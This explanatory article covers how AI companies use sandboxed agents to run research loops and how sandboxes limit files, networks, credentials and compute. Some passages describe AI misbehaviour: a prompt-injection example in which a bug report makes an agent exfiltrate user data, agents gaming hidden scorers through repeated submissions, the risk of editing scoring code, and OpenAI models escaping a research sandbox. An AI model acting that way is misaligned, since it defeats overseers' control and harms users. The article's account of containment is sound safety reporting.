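# Using sandboxed AI models to do the routine work of AI research

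## The idea, the phrase and the parts of AI research

AI companies use their own frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, to do much of the routine work of AI research: writing code, running experiments, repairing failed training runs and preparing training data. A company often uses one of these models internally before the public can use it. The model works as an agent, meaning that it repeatedly runs commands and reads the results instead of answering once. It works inside a sandbox, a computing environment that restricts which files, networks, credentials and machines a program can reach. A model that works inside a sandbox is called "boxed". The practice is sometimes called "grad student descent", after an old joke about improving models by having students try one change after another.

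Autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is a small public example of this pattern. In the evening, a researcher gives an agent a score to improve and a script that trains a small language model. The agent edits the script, trains the model for about five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the edit if the score improved and undoes it otherwise, then tries something else. By morning, the researcher has a list of changes, each with its result. VentureBeat reported that one overnight run got through 126 experiments, or about ten and a half hours of training.

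### What the student was tuning

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and a training run is the process that sets them. The training program feeds the model some text, has it predict each next piece, and measures how wrong the predictions were. That measure of error is the loss. Gradient descent is the rule for what happens next: calculate, for every parameter, whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the loss, then move all the parameters a small step in the helpful direction. In symbols,

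$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its slope and $\eta$ for the size of the step, which practitioners call the learning rate. A real run repeats this many thousands of times.

A toy model with one parameter $w$, which starts at 0, and a loss of $(w-3)^2$ shows why the learning rate matters. The loss is lowest at $w = 3$, and its slope at 0 is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves $w$ to 0.6, the second moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it gradually closer to 3. With a learning rate of 1, the first step moves $w$ to 6, the second returns it to 0, and it alternates between the two forever. With a learning rate above 1, each step moves $w$ farther from 3.

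Gradient descent does not choose $\eta$. Somebody has to set it before the run starts, along with the number of layers in the model, the amount of text processed per step, and other hyperparameters, which are settings that the learning algorithm uses but does not learn. A modern model can have dozens of them, according to *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2026), the slides for a talk on a decade of work on choosing them automatically. The traditional method was to pick a configuration, train the model to the end, look at the score, and pick another. The score is usually the loss on text held back from training, which shows whether the model learned something general or only memorised the training text.

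The slides call picking configurations by hand "Grad Student Descent", a pun on gradient descent. Gradient descent uses a slope for every parameter at every step, whereas a person choosing hyperparameters gets one number at the end of a whole run and has to guess which changes would improve it. In university laboratories, that person was often a graduate student.

### From a joke to a criticism

The earliest quotation in Wiktionary's entry for *graduate student descent* is a tweet of 6 April 2011 by Kat Scott, who called it the phrase of the day and explained it as "Optimization through graduate student tweaking." The joke may be a little older. Wiktionary attributes it to the computer scientist David McAllester, based on two secondhand accounts. A slide deck by Nicolas Pinto from December 2011 quotes McAllester using it, and Tim Vieira wrote in 2015 that he had picked up "Graduate Descent"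 from McAllester in 2011.

*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) treats the joke as a real problem. HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means finding an explanation that fits the results and presenting it as the original hypothesis. The paper describes grad student descent as a way of working that relies on HARKing. The student starts from an existing model, measures it, and tries modifications "without a sound hypothesis". When one of them helps a little, the student makes similar changes until they no longer help. By then the student often has a publishable result, and only afterwards comes up with an explanation for it.

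They concede that tinkering has produced models that work, but object that nobody ends up knowing why a change worked, or even whether it did. They cite Reimers and Gurevych, who found that changing only the random seed, which sets the random numbers a neural network starts from, made a statistically significant difference to the scores of leading methods. Students also keep reusing the same test data, so the winning design partly fits the quirks of that data. When Recht and colleagues built a fresh test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the accuracy of existing models fell by 4 to 15%.

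An agent working overnight has the same problems, and it makes the one about chance worse by trying more changes. Suppose that none of 126 changes had any real effect and that their scores differed only by luck, following a normal distribution. The best score would still, on average, be about two and a half standard deviations above the mean, which could easily be mistaken for a discovery. The standard remedy is to rerun the best changes with new random seeds and test them on data that the search didn't use.

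Gencoglu and colleagues also devote a section to researchers' reluctance to report failures, which leads others to waste effort repeating them. The agent does better than the student here because its log routinely records failures.

No single author seems to deserve credit for extending the phrase from students to agents, or to sandboxed models in particular. People were already comparing agents to students by March 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted Karpathy saying that autoresearch should next have many agents work in parallel, to imitate a whole research community rather than "a single PhD student", though he didn't use the pun. The phrase fits agents only loosely, since Wiktionary defines it as choosing hyperparameters by hand, whereas an agent automates the choice and can change much more than hyperparameters.

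### Settings search, research agents and recursive self-improvement

Engineers had automated part of the student's job long before language models could write usable code. The simplest method, random search, tries configurations at random and keeps the best. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick a promising configuration to try next. Jamieson and Talwalkar compared the two on 117 tuning problems and found that Bayesian optimisation beat random search but lost to random search running at twice the speed, so they worked on speed. Bad configurations tend to look bad early, so they used successive halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh had published in 2013 for a related problem. This method starts many short runs, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats. Jamieson and Talwalkar applied it to hyperparameters and proved that,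 given a large enough budget, it finds the best of the configurations it starts with. In the talk's illustration, four full runs reach 89% accuracy, while successive halving reaches 93% by spreading the same budget over sixteen configurations.

All of these programs search a space that a person has defined in advance. They never change a setting that nobody listed, so a search over learning rates cannot produce a new kind of layer.

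A research agent works on the code itself. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used Karpathy's autoresearch as a test problem, with a starting model of roughly 50 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The agent may change the model's shape, how it attends to earlier text, its starting parameter values, the learning-rate schedule, and the training loop. It may not change the data preparation or the scoring code, which are mostly in a separate file. Without that restriction, the agent could improve its score by editing the scoring code instead of improving the model.

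Some evidence suggests that the wider freedom is worth having. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent redesign an image-recognition model over about a hundred experiments, changing one thing at a time. The agent made quick gains at first, then tried several dozen ideas that led nowhere. Being allowed to make more kinds of change restarted its progress, while the underlying language model stayed the same. One run can't show how often a wider choice of changes would help a stuck agent, and the final design still fell short of the best models on ImageNet-1K, a large standard image test. But a plain settings search can try new kinds of change only if a person rewrites its list.

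Agents can also divide the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a team of Claude-based agents to work on a problem in AI safety, each in its own sandbox. The agents propose ideas, run experiments, analyse the results and share findings and code.

Recursive self-improvement goes much further than any of this, because it means AI that designs and builds its own successor, which then does the same. Karpathy's overnight agent is far from that, since it improves a small model, not itself. A company comes closer when it has its frontier model work on the code and data for its next one, but people still choose the goals and approve the big training runs.

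How long humans will stay in the cycle is disputed. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he sees more of this work than most people and also has a stake in it. He says he holds the view reluctantly and based it on public information. His forecast covers only one cycle. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether progress would then accelerate or level off. It adds that the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on automation may not settle the disagreement.

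### Six phases, and which of them are drudgery

How much of AI research an agent can take over depends on what tasks the research consists of, and until recently nobody had a detailed list. The US government's occupational database, O\*NET, describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks, but its entry for computer research scientists is no more detailed than phrases such as "analyze problems to develop solutions". *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, proposed a more detailed list, with over sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's summary of the proposal, *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), lists the categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

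Drudgery here means work that takes many hours, recurs from one project to the next, and has a result that is fairly easy to check. Epoch AI does not sort its tasks this way. The best guide is an earlier study for Epoch AI, *Automation of AI R&D*, for which Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. Its categories differ slightly from the six Epoch AI used later, so the match in the table is approximate.

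| Phase | Example task | Drudgery? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing whether to scale up a new training recipe | No |
| Design | Turning an idea into a plan for an experiment | Partly |
| Build | Writing and debugging the code for an experiment | Mostly |
| Run | Watching a training run and repairing it when something breaks | Yes |
| Analyse | Working out whether the results support the hypothesis | No |
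| Communicate | Writing a memo of the main findings | Partly |

The run phase is the clearest case of routine work. Owen's interviewees said that checking logs and resolving errors was time-consuming and often repetitive, and one of them painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs. Building is more mixed. All the interviewees said that engineering and debugging take a lot of time. A bug fix is easy to verify, but making a large system run efficiently takes more skill, and they disagreed about whether AI could do it. They also disagreed about how formulaic experiment planning is. Senior researchers already give some of the planning to juniors, which suggests that this part can at least be separated from the rest.

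Six of the eight interviewees stressed that choosing the problem and forming the hypothesis matter enormously to a project, though their descriptions suggest that this takes little dedicated time. So an agent could take over most of a researcher's working day and still leave the researcher the part that decides whether the project succeeds. One interviewee doubted that this part can be separated so neatly from the routine work. When the work is really new, they said, writing the code yourself is how you notice the decisions it involves, and you need that knowledge later when something goes wrong. If that's right, researchers come to understand their own experiments partly by doing work that looks like drudgery.

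The interviews also show how quickly expectations go out of date. In August 2024, all eight interviewees said that automation over the next five years would concentrate on implementation rather than hypotheses and analysis. Only two expected agents to turn a plain-language description into a working experiment in that time. Nineteen months later, Karpathy's agent was doing this on a small model and choosing the experiments too. Its choices were modest, its analysis compared two numbers, and a person had picked the problem, the score and the time limit.

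Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. A 4 means that the AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the output. The authors say the ratings are their own impressions. They also point out that a list of human tasks could miss the change altogether if AI systems come to do research in a very different way. For instance, agents may not need to write each other memos.

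## What the sandbox allows and what it costs

To do any of these tasks, an agent needs somewhere to run code. A research sandbox provides this, along with a task, some starting code, data, a computing budget and a program that scores the results. Each run produces changed code, logs and scores, and a person or another program decides what to keep.

### What goes in and what comes out

In *Scientist World*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) turned 1,000 published AI papers into environments of this kind. One of the papers is about whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can train without normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. The agent receives four briefing files, which give the research question, the number to improve (here, accuracy on a reduced version of the ImageNet image test), the kinds of change that would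 count as an answer, and the changes the agent may not make. For example, it may not use a larger model or more data, because either could raise accuracy without answering the question.

The environment also holds the data, the scoring program and a working copy of the paper's method, which is the baseline. The agent can test its ideas any number of times on half of the evaluation, but the other half stays hidden. An average environment has 59 files and about 3,800 lines of code, so it is more like a small research project than an exam question.

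METR, which tests frontier models, uses a smaller collection called RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists the collection's seven research-engineering environments and which models succeeded in each.

The output is simplest when the task is ordinary programming. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the manual for the online version of the company's coding agent Codex, the agent gets a copy of the user's code, runs commands in a loop, and finishes with an answer and a "diff", which lists the lines it changed. The user can accept the changes or ask for more work. A researcher also needs the logs and scores, because a diff doesn't show whether the changes helped.

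### Files, network, credentials, processors and time

Research agents usually work in a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tested agents on 100 research tasks under fairly typical limits. Each agent had a folder with the problem, which it could read but not change, and a separate workspace where it could write. Limits like these protect the task and the data from accidents as well as from cheating.

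Some files are safer outside the sandbox. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of agents work on an AI safety problem and removed all the correct answers from the agents' sandboxes. An agent had to send its predictions to a scoring program outside its sandbox, which returned only a score. The researchers also kept the important logs outside so that an agent couldn't delete them by mistake.

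An agent that sees only its score can still learn which guesses raise it if it submits often enough. Wen and colleagues found that a cap on submissions prevented this only when it was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents rationed their submissions and went back to the same tricks. Ten scores would be far too few for an overnight search like Karpathy's.

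Network limits prevent leaks of private code and data and keep out harmful material. One danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a bug report contains a command, and an agent that runs it while trying to fix the bug sends some of the user's information to a stranger's server. Anthropic limits access to both files and the network in its coding agent, Claude Code, so a model that follows hidden instructions still can't change sensitive system files or contact an unapproved server.

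The internet may also contain the answers to a research test. *ResearchGym* (2026), which asked agents to improve on published AI research, let them search the web but filtered out anything later than October 2024. It also blocked 160 web addresses connected to the papers in the test.

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a program act in somebody's name, for instance to open a private data store or rent more computers. Codex's set-up scripts can use them to prepare the container, but Codex removes them before the agent starts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether because of a careless user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected route to its goal.

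AI experiments mostly run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which are expensive and shared among many projects. The *AutoResearch* test tied each container to its assigned GPU, so an agent couldn't see or use any others. In *Scientist World*, the agents that build the environments submit experiments to a shared pool instead of running them on their own machines. An agent goes idle after submitting a job and resumes with the logs when the job ends. A program outside the agent's control tracks GPU time and enforces a ceiling of 70 hours per paper. The median paper needed less than half an hour, so the ceiling matters mainly for the few projects that would otherwise use far more GPU time than the rest.

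Time limits free the machine when an agent gets stuck and make comparisons between agents fair. The right limit depends on the work. The *AutoResearch* test stopped agents after four hours, and *ResearchGym* allowed twelve hours and $10 of spending on language models. *BixBench3* (2026), which assigned agents whole studies in computational biology, gave them a full day.

### Why research strains these limits

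A model can answer a question without files, network access or credentials, because it only has to read and write text. To do research, an agent also has to install software, fetch large datasets, send jobs to shared machines and often call other models, and each of these requires an opening in the sandbox.

Sandboxed agents most often need software. OpenAI advises Codex users that the agent often performs better with more tools installed. One way to provide them safely is to open the network only temporarily. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a system that automates research projects, starts with more than 80 scientific packages installed. By default, it turns the network on to install anything else and fetch data, then turns it off before the experiment begins. This works well if the agent can predict what it will need. If it turns out to lack a dataset halfway through an experiment, it has to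 stop and start again.

*AutoResearchClaw* also checks the agent's code before running it and rejects code that launches other programs or opens network connections. This precaution is sensible for a small experiment, but it would forbid much of the work that a frontier laboratory most wants to hand over, because a large training run has to start programs on many machines and pass data between them.

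*BixBench3* used a more flexible arrangement. Its agents could always reach the standard software sites. For anything else, an agent had to submit the address and a reason, and a second model approved or refused the request. The second model refused pages that could reveal the expected answer, such as the original paper, and allowed manuals and general reference data. This gives the agent more of what it needs, but the boundary now depends on a model's judgment, and Anthropic points out that such defences always miss some cases.

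A fixed list of approved sites restricts an agent less than it seems to. OpenAI's ready-made list for Codex has about 70 entries, including GitHub, where anybody can publish code. Anthropic used to think of such a list as a filter on destinations but now thinks of it as a grant of abilities, because the agent can use every function available at an approved address. A site that offers downloads may also accept uploads, so OpenAI lets users block the types of request that normally send or change data. Some openings are unavoidable. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, has to contact Anthropic's servers because the model it needs runs there.

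Shared tools have a similar drawback. In Wen and colleagues' project, a common forum and code store let agents build on each other's results but also connected their otherwise separate sandboxes.

Tighter restrictions therefore make a model less useful. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. It now routinely gives Claude that much access, and says its developers are more productive as a result. Anthropic divides the risk into the chance that something goes wrong and the damage that would follow. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, while wider access has increased the possible damage.

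But a firm boundary can also make an agent more useful. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Users approved about 93% of requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. After Anthropic added a sandbox where the agent could act freely, requests fell by 84%. An agent that stops every few minutes for approval can't be left to run experiments overnight. Restrictions hurt research when they cut off something the experiment needs.

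### What tighter restrictions cost OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a research sandbox and reached outside systems, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The company's response is the best public evidence of what a frontier laboratory loses by tightening restrictions.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The company restored a limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also began to require stronger sandboxes for code that models write, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and added network barriers so that reaching the internet would take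 more than one breach.

OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no overall figure for either. Automated systems monitor what the models do and alert staff to anything suspicious. OpenAI estimated that this takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, though the share varies a good deal between workloads. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

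The disruption affected training as well as day-to-day research. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Many of the tasks involve running code, and each attempt needs a container to run it in. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company shut down its container service for training on 20 July and later brought it back with heavy restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, which Forlini called the company's first pause in development over safety. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August.

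On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model with such capabilities as one that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then imposed a narrower restriction, allowing Astra to run only in more secure research environments. Over the next week, the GPU capacity allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

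A rise of 17.2% could make up for most of a fall of 59.2% because the other models had far more capacity to begin with. If $A$ is the Astra-class allocation before the restriction and $B$ is the allocation to everything else, then

$$0.172\,B \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B \approx 2.9\,A$$

Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the total before the restriction and just over a tenth after it, while the total fell by only about 2%.

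The restriction reduced work on the model that worried OpenAI, but it left very few processors idle because researchers found other uses for them. OpenAI thinks this happened because computing stays valuable when a new control arrives, so researchers move it to work the control doesn't cover. A company or government that restricts one model at a time should expect the same result. Limiting what one model can reach is also different from limiting how fast a company's models improve.

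How much research the company loses depends on how well the other models can substitute for Astra. A team testing a new training method can often try it on another model and bring the result back to Astra later, in which case the restriction mostly just delays the work. But research on Astra's own behaviour can't be done on another model.

The figures don't show which case is more common. They cover one week and one kind of training at one company, and they measure processor use rather than discoveries. OpenAI claims only that the pattern is consistent with substitution, and adds that researchers' anecdotes agree with it. The totals also leave out the engineers' time and the delay to the big runs, which may well have mattered more than the processor use.

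OpenAI's next restriction was broader. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company's top models now train on a cached web, where they can still look things up, but only in stored copies of web pages, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*. The rule applies to all frontier training, so a team can't avoid it by switching to another frontier model. OpenAI then had its own agents test the new barriers, and they found weaknesses.

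## How an agent runs experiments in a loop

Inside its sandbox, an agent improves a model by repeating a short cycle of edits and tests. The simplest version works like this:

1. Train the unchanged model once and record its score as the baseline.
2. Read the training script and the log of earlier experiments, then propose a change.
3. Edit the script to make the change.
4. Train for a fixed time.
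5. Read the score on held-out text. If the run crashed, fix the bug or abandon the change.
6. Keep the edit if the score beats the best so far. Otherwise restore the previous version.
7. Record the change, the score and the decision.
8. Go back to step 2 until time runs out.

### One pass with numbers

Karpathy's autoresearch scores a model in bits per byte, where lower is better. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Average loss per token would be an unfair score, because a model with a larger vocabulary has longer tokens, and a longer token is harder to predict. Low, in notes on Karpathy's code, explains that the program instead adds up the loss over the held-out text, converts it to bits, and divides by the length of the text in bytes:

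$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

Suppose the held-out text is a million bytes long and the unchanged model's total loss is 597,750. That comes to about 862,400 bits, so the baseline is 0.8624. The agent reads the script, sees that the learning rate starts to fall only near the end of the run, and proposes lowering it sooner. It edits one line and trains for five minutes. The total loss is now 597,400, which gives a score of 0.8619, so the agent keeps the edit. After four experiments the log might look like this:

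| Run | Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | 0.8624 | |
| 1 | Lower the learning rate sooner | 0.8619 | Keep |
| 2 | Process twice as much text per step | 0.8631 | Undo |
| 3 | Add four layers | Out of memory | Undo |
| 4 | Shrink the starting values of the last layer | 0.8617 | Keep |

Run 4 builds on run 1 because the agent has undone the changes from runs 2 and 3. The numbers in this example are invented but about the right size. Blockchain News' *Karpathy's Nanochat Hits 2-Hour GPT-2 Training on 8x H100* reports that one of Karpathy's agents made 110 changes in about 12 hours and lowered this score from 0.8624 to 0.8580.

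### What autoresearch found

Karpathy had tuned models by hand for well over a decade before he automated the work (*Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*). His agent may edit and improve the code for the model and its training process, which is only 630 lines long (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). The researcher improves the agent's instructions, which are written in plain English in a separate file.

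*Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List) praises the fixed five-minute limit because it lets the agent compare very different changes fairly. For example, a larger model may learn more from each sentence but take longer to process it, and the score shows whether the extra learning outweighs the lost time. But a change that helps only late in a long run will look useless.

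The best-known result came from what Karpathy calls "a private version of autoresearch", which worked on a 12-layer model. Kahn reported that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Karpathy's *Leaderboard* notes for nanochat track how fast people can train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on one machine with eight GPUs. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a cut of 10.9%, so Kahn's figure is right. At the public version's limit of five minutes per run, 700 runs would take 58 hours one after another, so the runs must have been shorter or overlapped, unless "two days" is a loose description.

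The agent was trying to lower the small model's validation loss, meaning its error on held-out text, not to save time on the larger model. Karpathy then applied the changes it found to a 24-layer model. With them, the larger model learned more from the same text, so he could stop training it after 8.7 tokens per parameter instead of 9.5.

Several of the improvements corrected faults in a script that Karpathy had already tuned. Blockchain News' *Karpathy's Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* has the fullest list. Attention, the part of the model that determines how much each earlier word counts in predicting the next one, was too diffuse. The script scaled attention's inputs to a standard size without a multiplier to sharpen the result, and the agent added one. Some layers could use only a short stretch of earlier text, and the agent lengthened it. A set of extra learned values that feed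 into attention lacked regularisation, a technique that discourages a model from fitting quirks of its training text. The agent also corrected the optimiser's settings for averaging over past steps, and adjusted the model's starting values and its weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly during training.

Most of these changes are routine, and Latent Space likewise says the loop can find improvements that add up and carry over to a larger model without doing novel research. In the same month, a human contributor called ddudek made a bigger improvement by finding a better training dataset, after Karpathy had tried several others without success. The switch accounted for most of a 27% fall, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The public version of autoresearch couldn't have found this improvement because it keeps the data fixed.

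Kahn reports that some critics thought Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, the automated search over settings and model designs that large companies had used for years. Karpathy replied that the older searches over model designs were far weaker, because a language model can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. In a Hacker News discussion that simonpure started, a reader asked how the agent would compare with Bayesian optimisation over the same number of five-minute runs. Karpathy gave reasons to expect the agent to do better, such as its ability to narrow in on a good setting step by step, but no measurements. He conceded that many of the agent's changes did seem to be tuning of existing settings, and said the models felt "cagy" and "scared" when a problem was too open-ended.

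The instructions make a difference too. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to take ideas from a related project. The agent still did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote new architectural code, some of which helped. The time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

### Parallel runs, evolution and trees

The simple loop tries one change at a time and always builds on its best version so far. That makes it slow, and it can get stuck. If two changes help only when combined, the agent will reject each one and never try the pair.

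Running experiments in parallel makes the search faster but less efficient. In one trial, autoresearch on 16 GPUs reached the same score as on one GPU in about an eighth of the time, so it used about twice as much GPU time in total. The agent can't use the results of one experiment to design another that runs at the same time. But with many GPUs, it can test combinations of changes that it would otherwise skip.

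Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tested parallel runs on two tasks: improving the reinforcement learning that teaches a small model to solve maths problems, and training a 124-million-parameter model faster. In their system, a language model writes a batch of ideas in plain language, the same or another model turns each idea into code, and a scheduler sends the experiments to free GPUs. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed 50 independent ideas for the maths task, the best reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the baseline method.

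Si and colleagues then used evolutionary search, which learns from one batch before starting the next. At first, half the ideas in each new batch combine the strengths of earlier ideas that beat the baseline, and the other half are meant to be unlike anything tried before. This second share shrinks as the search goes on. Over ten batches, accuracy on the maths problem rose to 69.4%. On the other problem, the time needed to reach a target loss fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. Some of this improvement came from running more experiments, so they also used GPT-5 to compare the two methods with the same number of ideas. Three batches of 80 ideas with evolution did clearly better than 240 independent ideas.

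The search slightly beat the best student in a Stanford course, who had reached 68.8% on the same maths problem. But the best human entry for the training-speed problem took 2.1 minutes, about nine times as fast as the search's best. Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving from batch to batch, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet levelled off early. Sonnet's winning result came in an early batch, when it dropped part of the standard method and carefully tuned the rest.

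Tree search keeps every version, so the agent can return to an old one and take it in a new direction. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) describes each experiment as a node in the tree, with its code, logs and score. The agent picks a node to build on, changes it, and adds the result as a new branch. How much this helps depends on how the agent picks. AIRA-dojo, the agent used in the paper, always builds on the highest-scoring version, much as the simple loop does, so it benefits less from the other branches than an agent that sometimes returns to them. The paper uses tree search in all its comparisons, so we can't tell from its results how much the tree itself contributes.

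An agent can also be wrong about why a version scored well, since one version often combines several changes. Testing each change alone doesn't reliably show which ones helped, because one change may depend on another. A new way of representing the data may do nothing until the agent adds a training objective that uses it, and the objective may be meaningless without the representation. In *DAGLoop*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent work out which changes depend on which, then test each one with its prerequisites in place. In this example, it would test the objective by comparing the representation plus the objective with the representation alone. On 36 tasks in programming and model development, this system scored 0.646 on average, against 0.583 for an ordinary agent using the same language model.

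### Predicting which experiments deserve a run

All these methods have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea is good. An agent can write a new idea in minutes, but testing it on a larger model may take days, so a rough prediction of the result can save a lot of computing.

In August 2026, Foster and colleagues added a preference model to AIRA-dojo. The agent writes 15 candidate changes instead of one, the preference model compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. They chose comparisons because language models had been unreliable at predicting a candidate's score. They built two versions of the preference model. One reads the code, the plans and the scores of earlier experiments, and the other first runs five-minute pilot experiments in a copy of the sandbox.

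They tested both on 20 machine learning tasks, with 24 hours on one GPU per task and ten repeats. A score of 1 means matching the best published result. The average score rose from 0.684 without a preference model to 0.711 with the version that only reads and 0.729 with pilots. Both reached the original agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours. Running all 15 candidates each time and keeping the best would have given 0.748 if the extra runs had taken no time, so the two versions achieved about 42% and 70% of the possible gain, respectively.

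Results varied widely around that average. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either preference model had about a 59% chance of beating a run without one, and the lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals were barely above 50%.

Even short pilots improve the predictions considerably. When Foster and colleagues tested the method on pairs of old experiments, leading language models that only read picked the better one 65 to 67% of the time. A model that could run five-minute pilots got 79% right, and with four hours it got 84%. Pilots on the full dataset gave better predictions than pilots on a sample, even though there was time for only a shortened training run.

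In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked the harder question of how much each change would alter the score. They collected 288 ideas from three language models on eight tasks, and asked the models to make about half of them harmful to the score so that outcomes would vary. The best of five predictors, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the ideas and had an $R^2$ of 0.49, meaning its predictions accounted for about half the variation in outcomes. All five underestimated large effects. Accuracy depended heavily on the task, and Opus 5.5's $R^2$ was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for recognising dog breeds.

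An $R^2$ of 0.49 is high enough to help a model choose good ideas. If predictions and outcomes follow a normal distribution, a model's top-ranked idea achieves, on average, $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's advantage over an average idea. That is $\sqrt{0.49} = 70\%$ for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five.

Records of past experiments improve predictions further. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, using 2,653 experiments that had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours. They measured how well a model ranked new changes, on a scale where 0 means no relation to the true order and 1 means a perfect match. Showing the model earlier results from the same project raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In one project, they tried 13 language models, and the worst model with records did slightly better than the best model without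 them. When an agent could run only 24 experiments, records from the same project increased its best gain by 15.8%, and records from other projects by 11.6%.

A company that has logged thousands of experiments should therefore be able to choose its next ones better than a newcomer with the same language model, and its failures are worth recording too. But the records can mislead when two projects start from different baselines. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a change to nanochat would help, because similar changes had helped in other projects. The change made the model worse, because nanochat already used the optimiser in question. A language model without any records predicted the loss almost exactly.

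### Training the model that proposes ideas

A company could also use experimental results to train an agent, instead of giving it records to read. Si and colleagues tried this in January 2026 with Qwen3-30B, an open model. The model proposed ideas, their system ran them, and reinforcement learning made the model more likely to propose ideas that scored well. On the maths problem, the average score of its ideas rose from 25% to 34%, but the best idea in each batch didn't improve. The average was below the 48% baseline partly because ideas that failed to run counted as zero.

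This is partly because complicated ideas failed to run more often and scored zero, so the training favoured simple ones. On the training-speed problem, versions of two easy changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 by the end of training. A researcher needs one excellent idea more than a hundred acceptable ones, but this training pushed the model towards acceptable ones. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising repetition, but saw no clear gain early on and stopped.

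### When luck looks like progress

The simple loop takes no account of luck, because it keeps any change whose single score beats the best single score so far.

The best of 126 useless changes would look about $2.5s$ better than average, where $s$ is the standard deviation, and the best of 700 would look about $3.1s$ better. A given change has only about a one in a thousand chance of looking that good, but among 700 there is about an even chance that at least one will. If $s$ were 0.0003 in the invented log above, the best of 700 useless changes would seem to improve the score by about 0.0009, nearly twice the gain in run 1.

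The agent would keep several useless changes along the way. It keeps one whenever a score sets a new record, and the $k$th score in a random series is the best so far with probability $1/k$. Counting the baseline as the first score, the expected number of changes kept is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{701} \approx 6.1$$

The log would show about six improvements, each better than the last, though nothing had improved.

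Lucky scores also make the agent reject real improvements. Once the record is $3.1s$ too good, a change with a true benefit of $1s$ needs $2.1s$ of luck to beat it, so the agent will reject it about 98% of the time.

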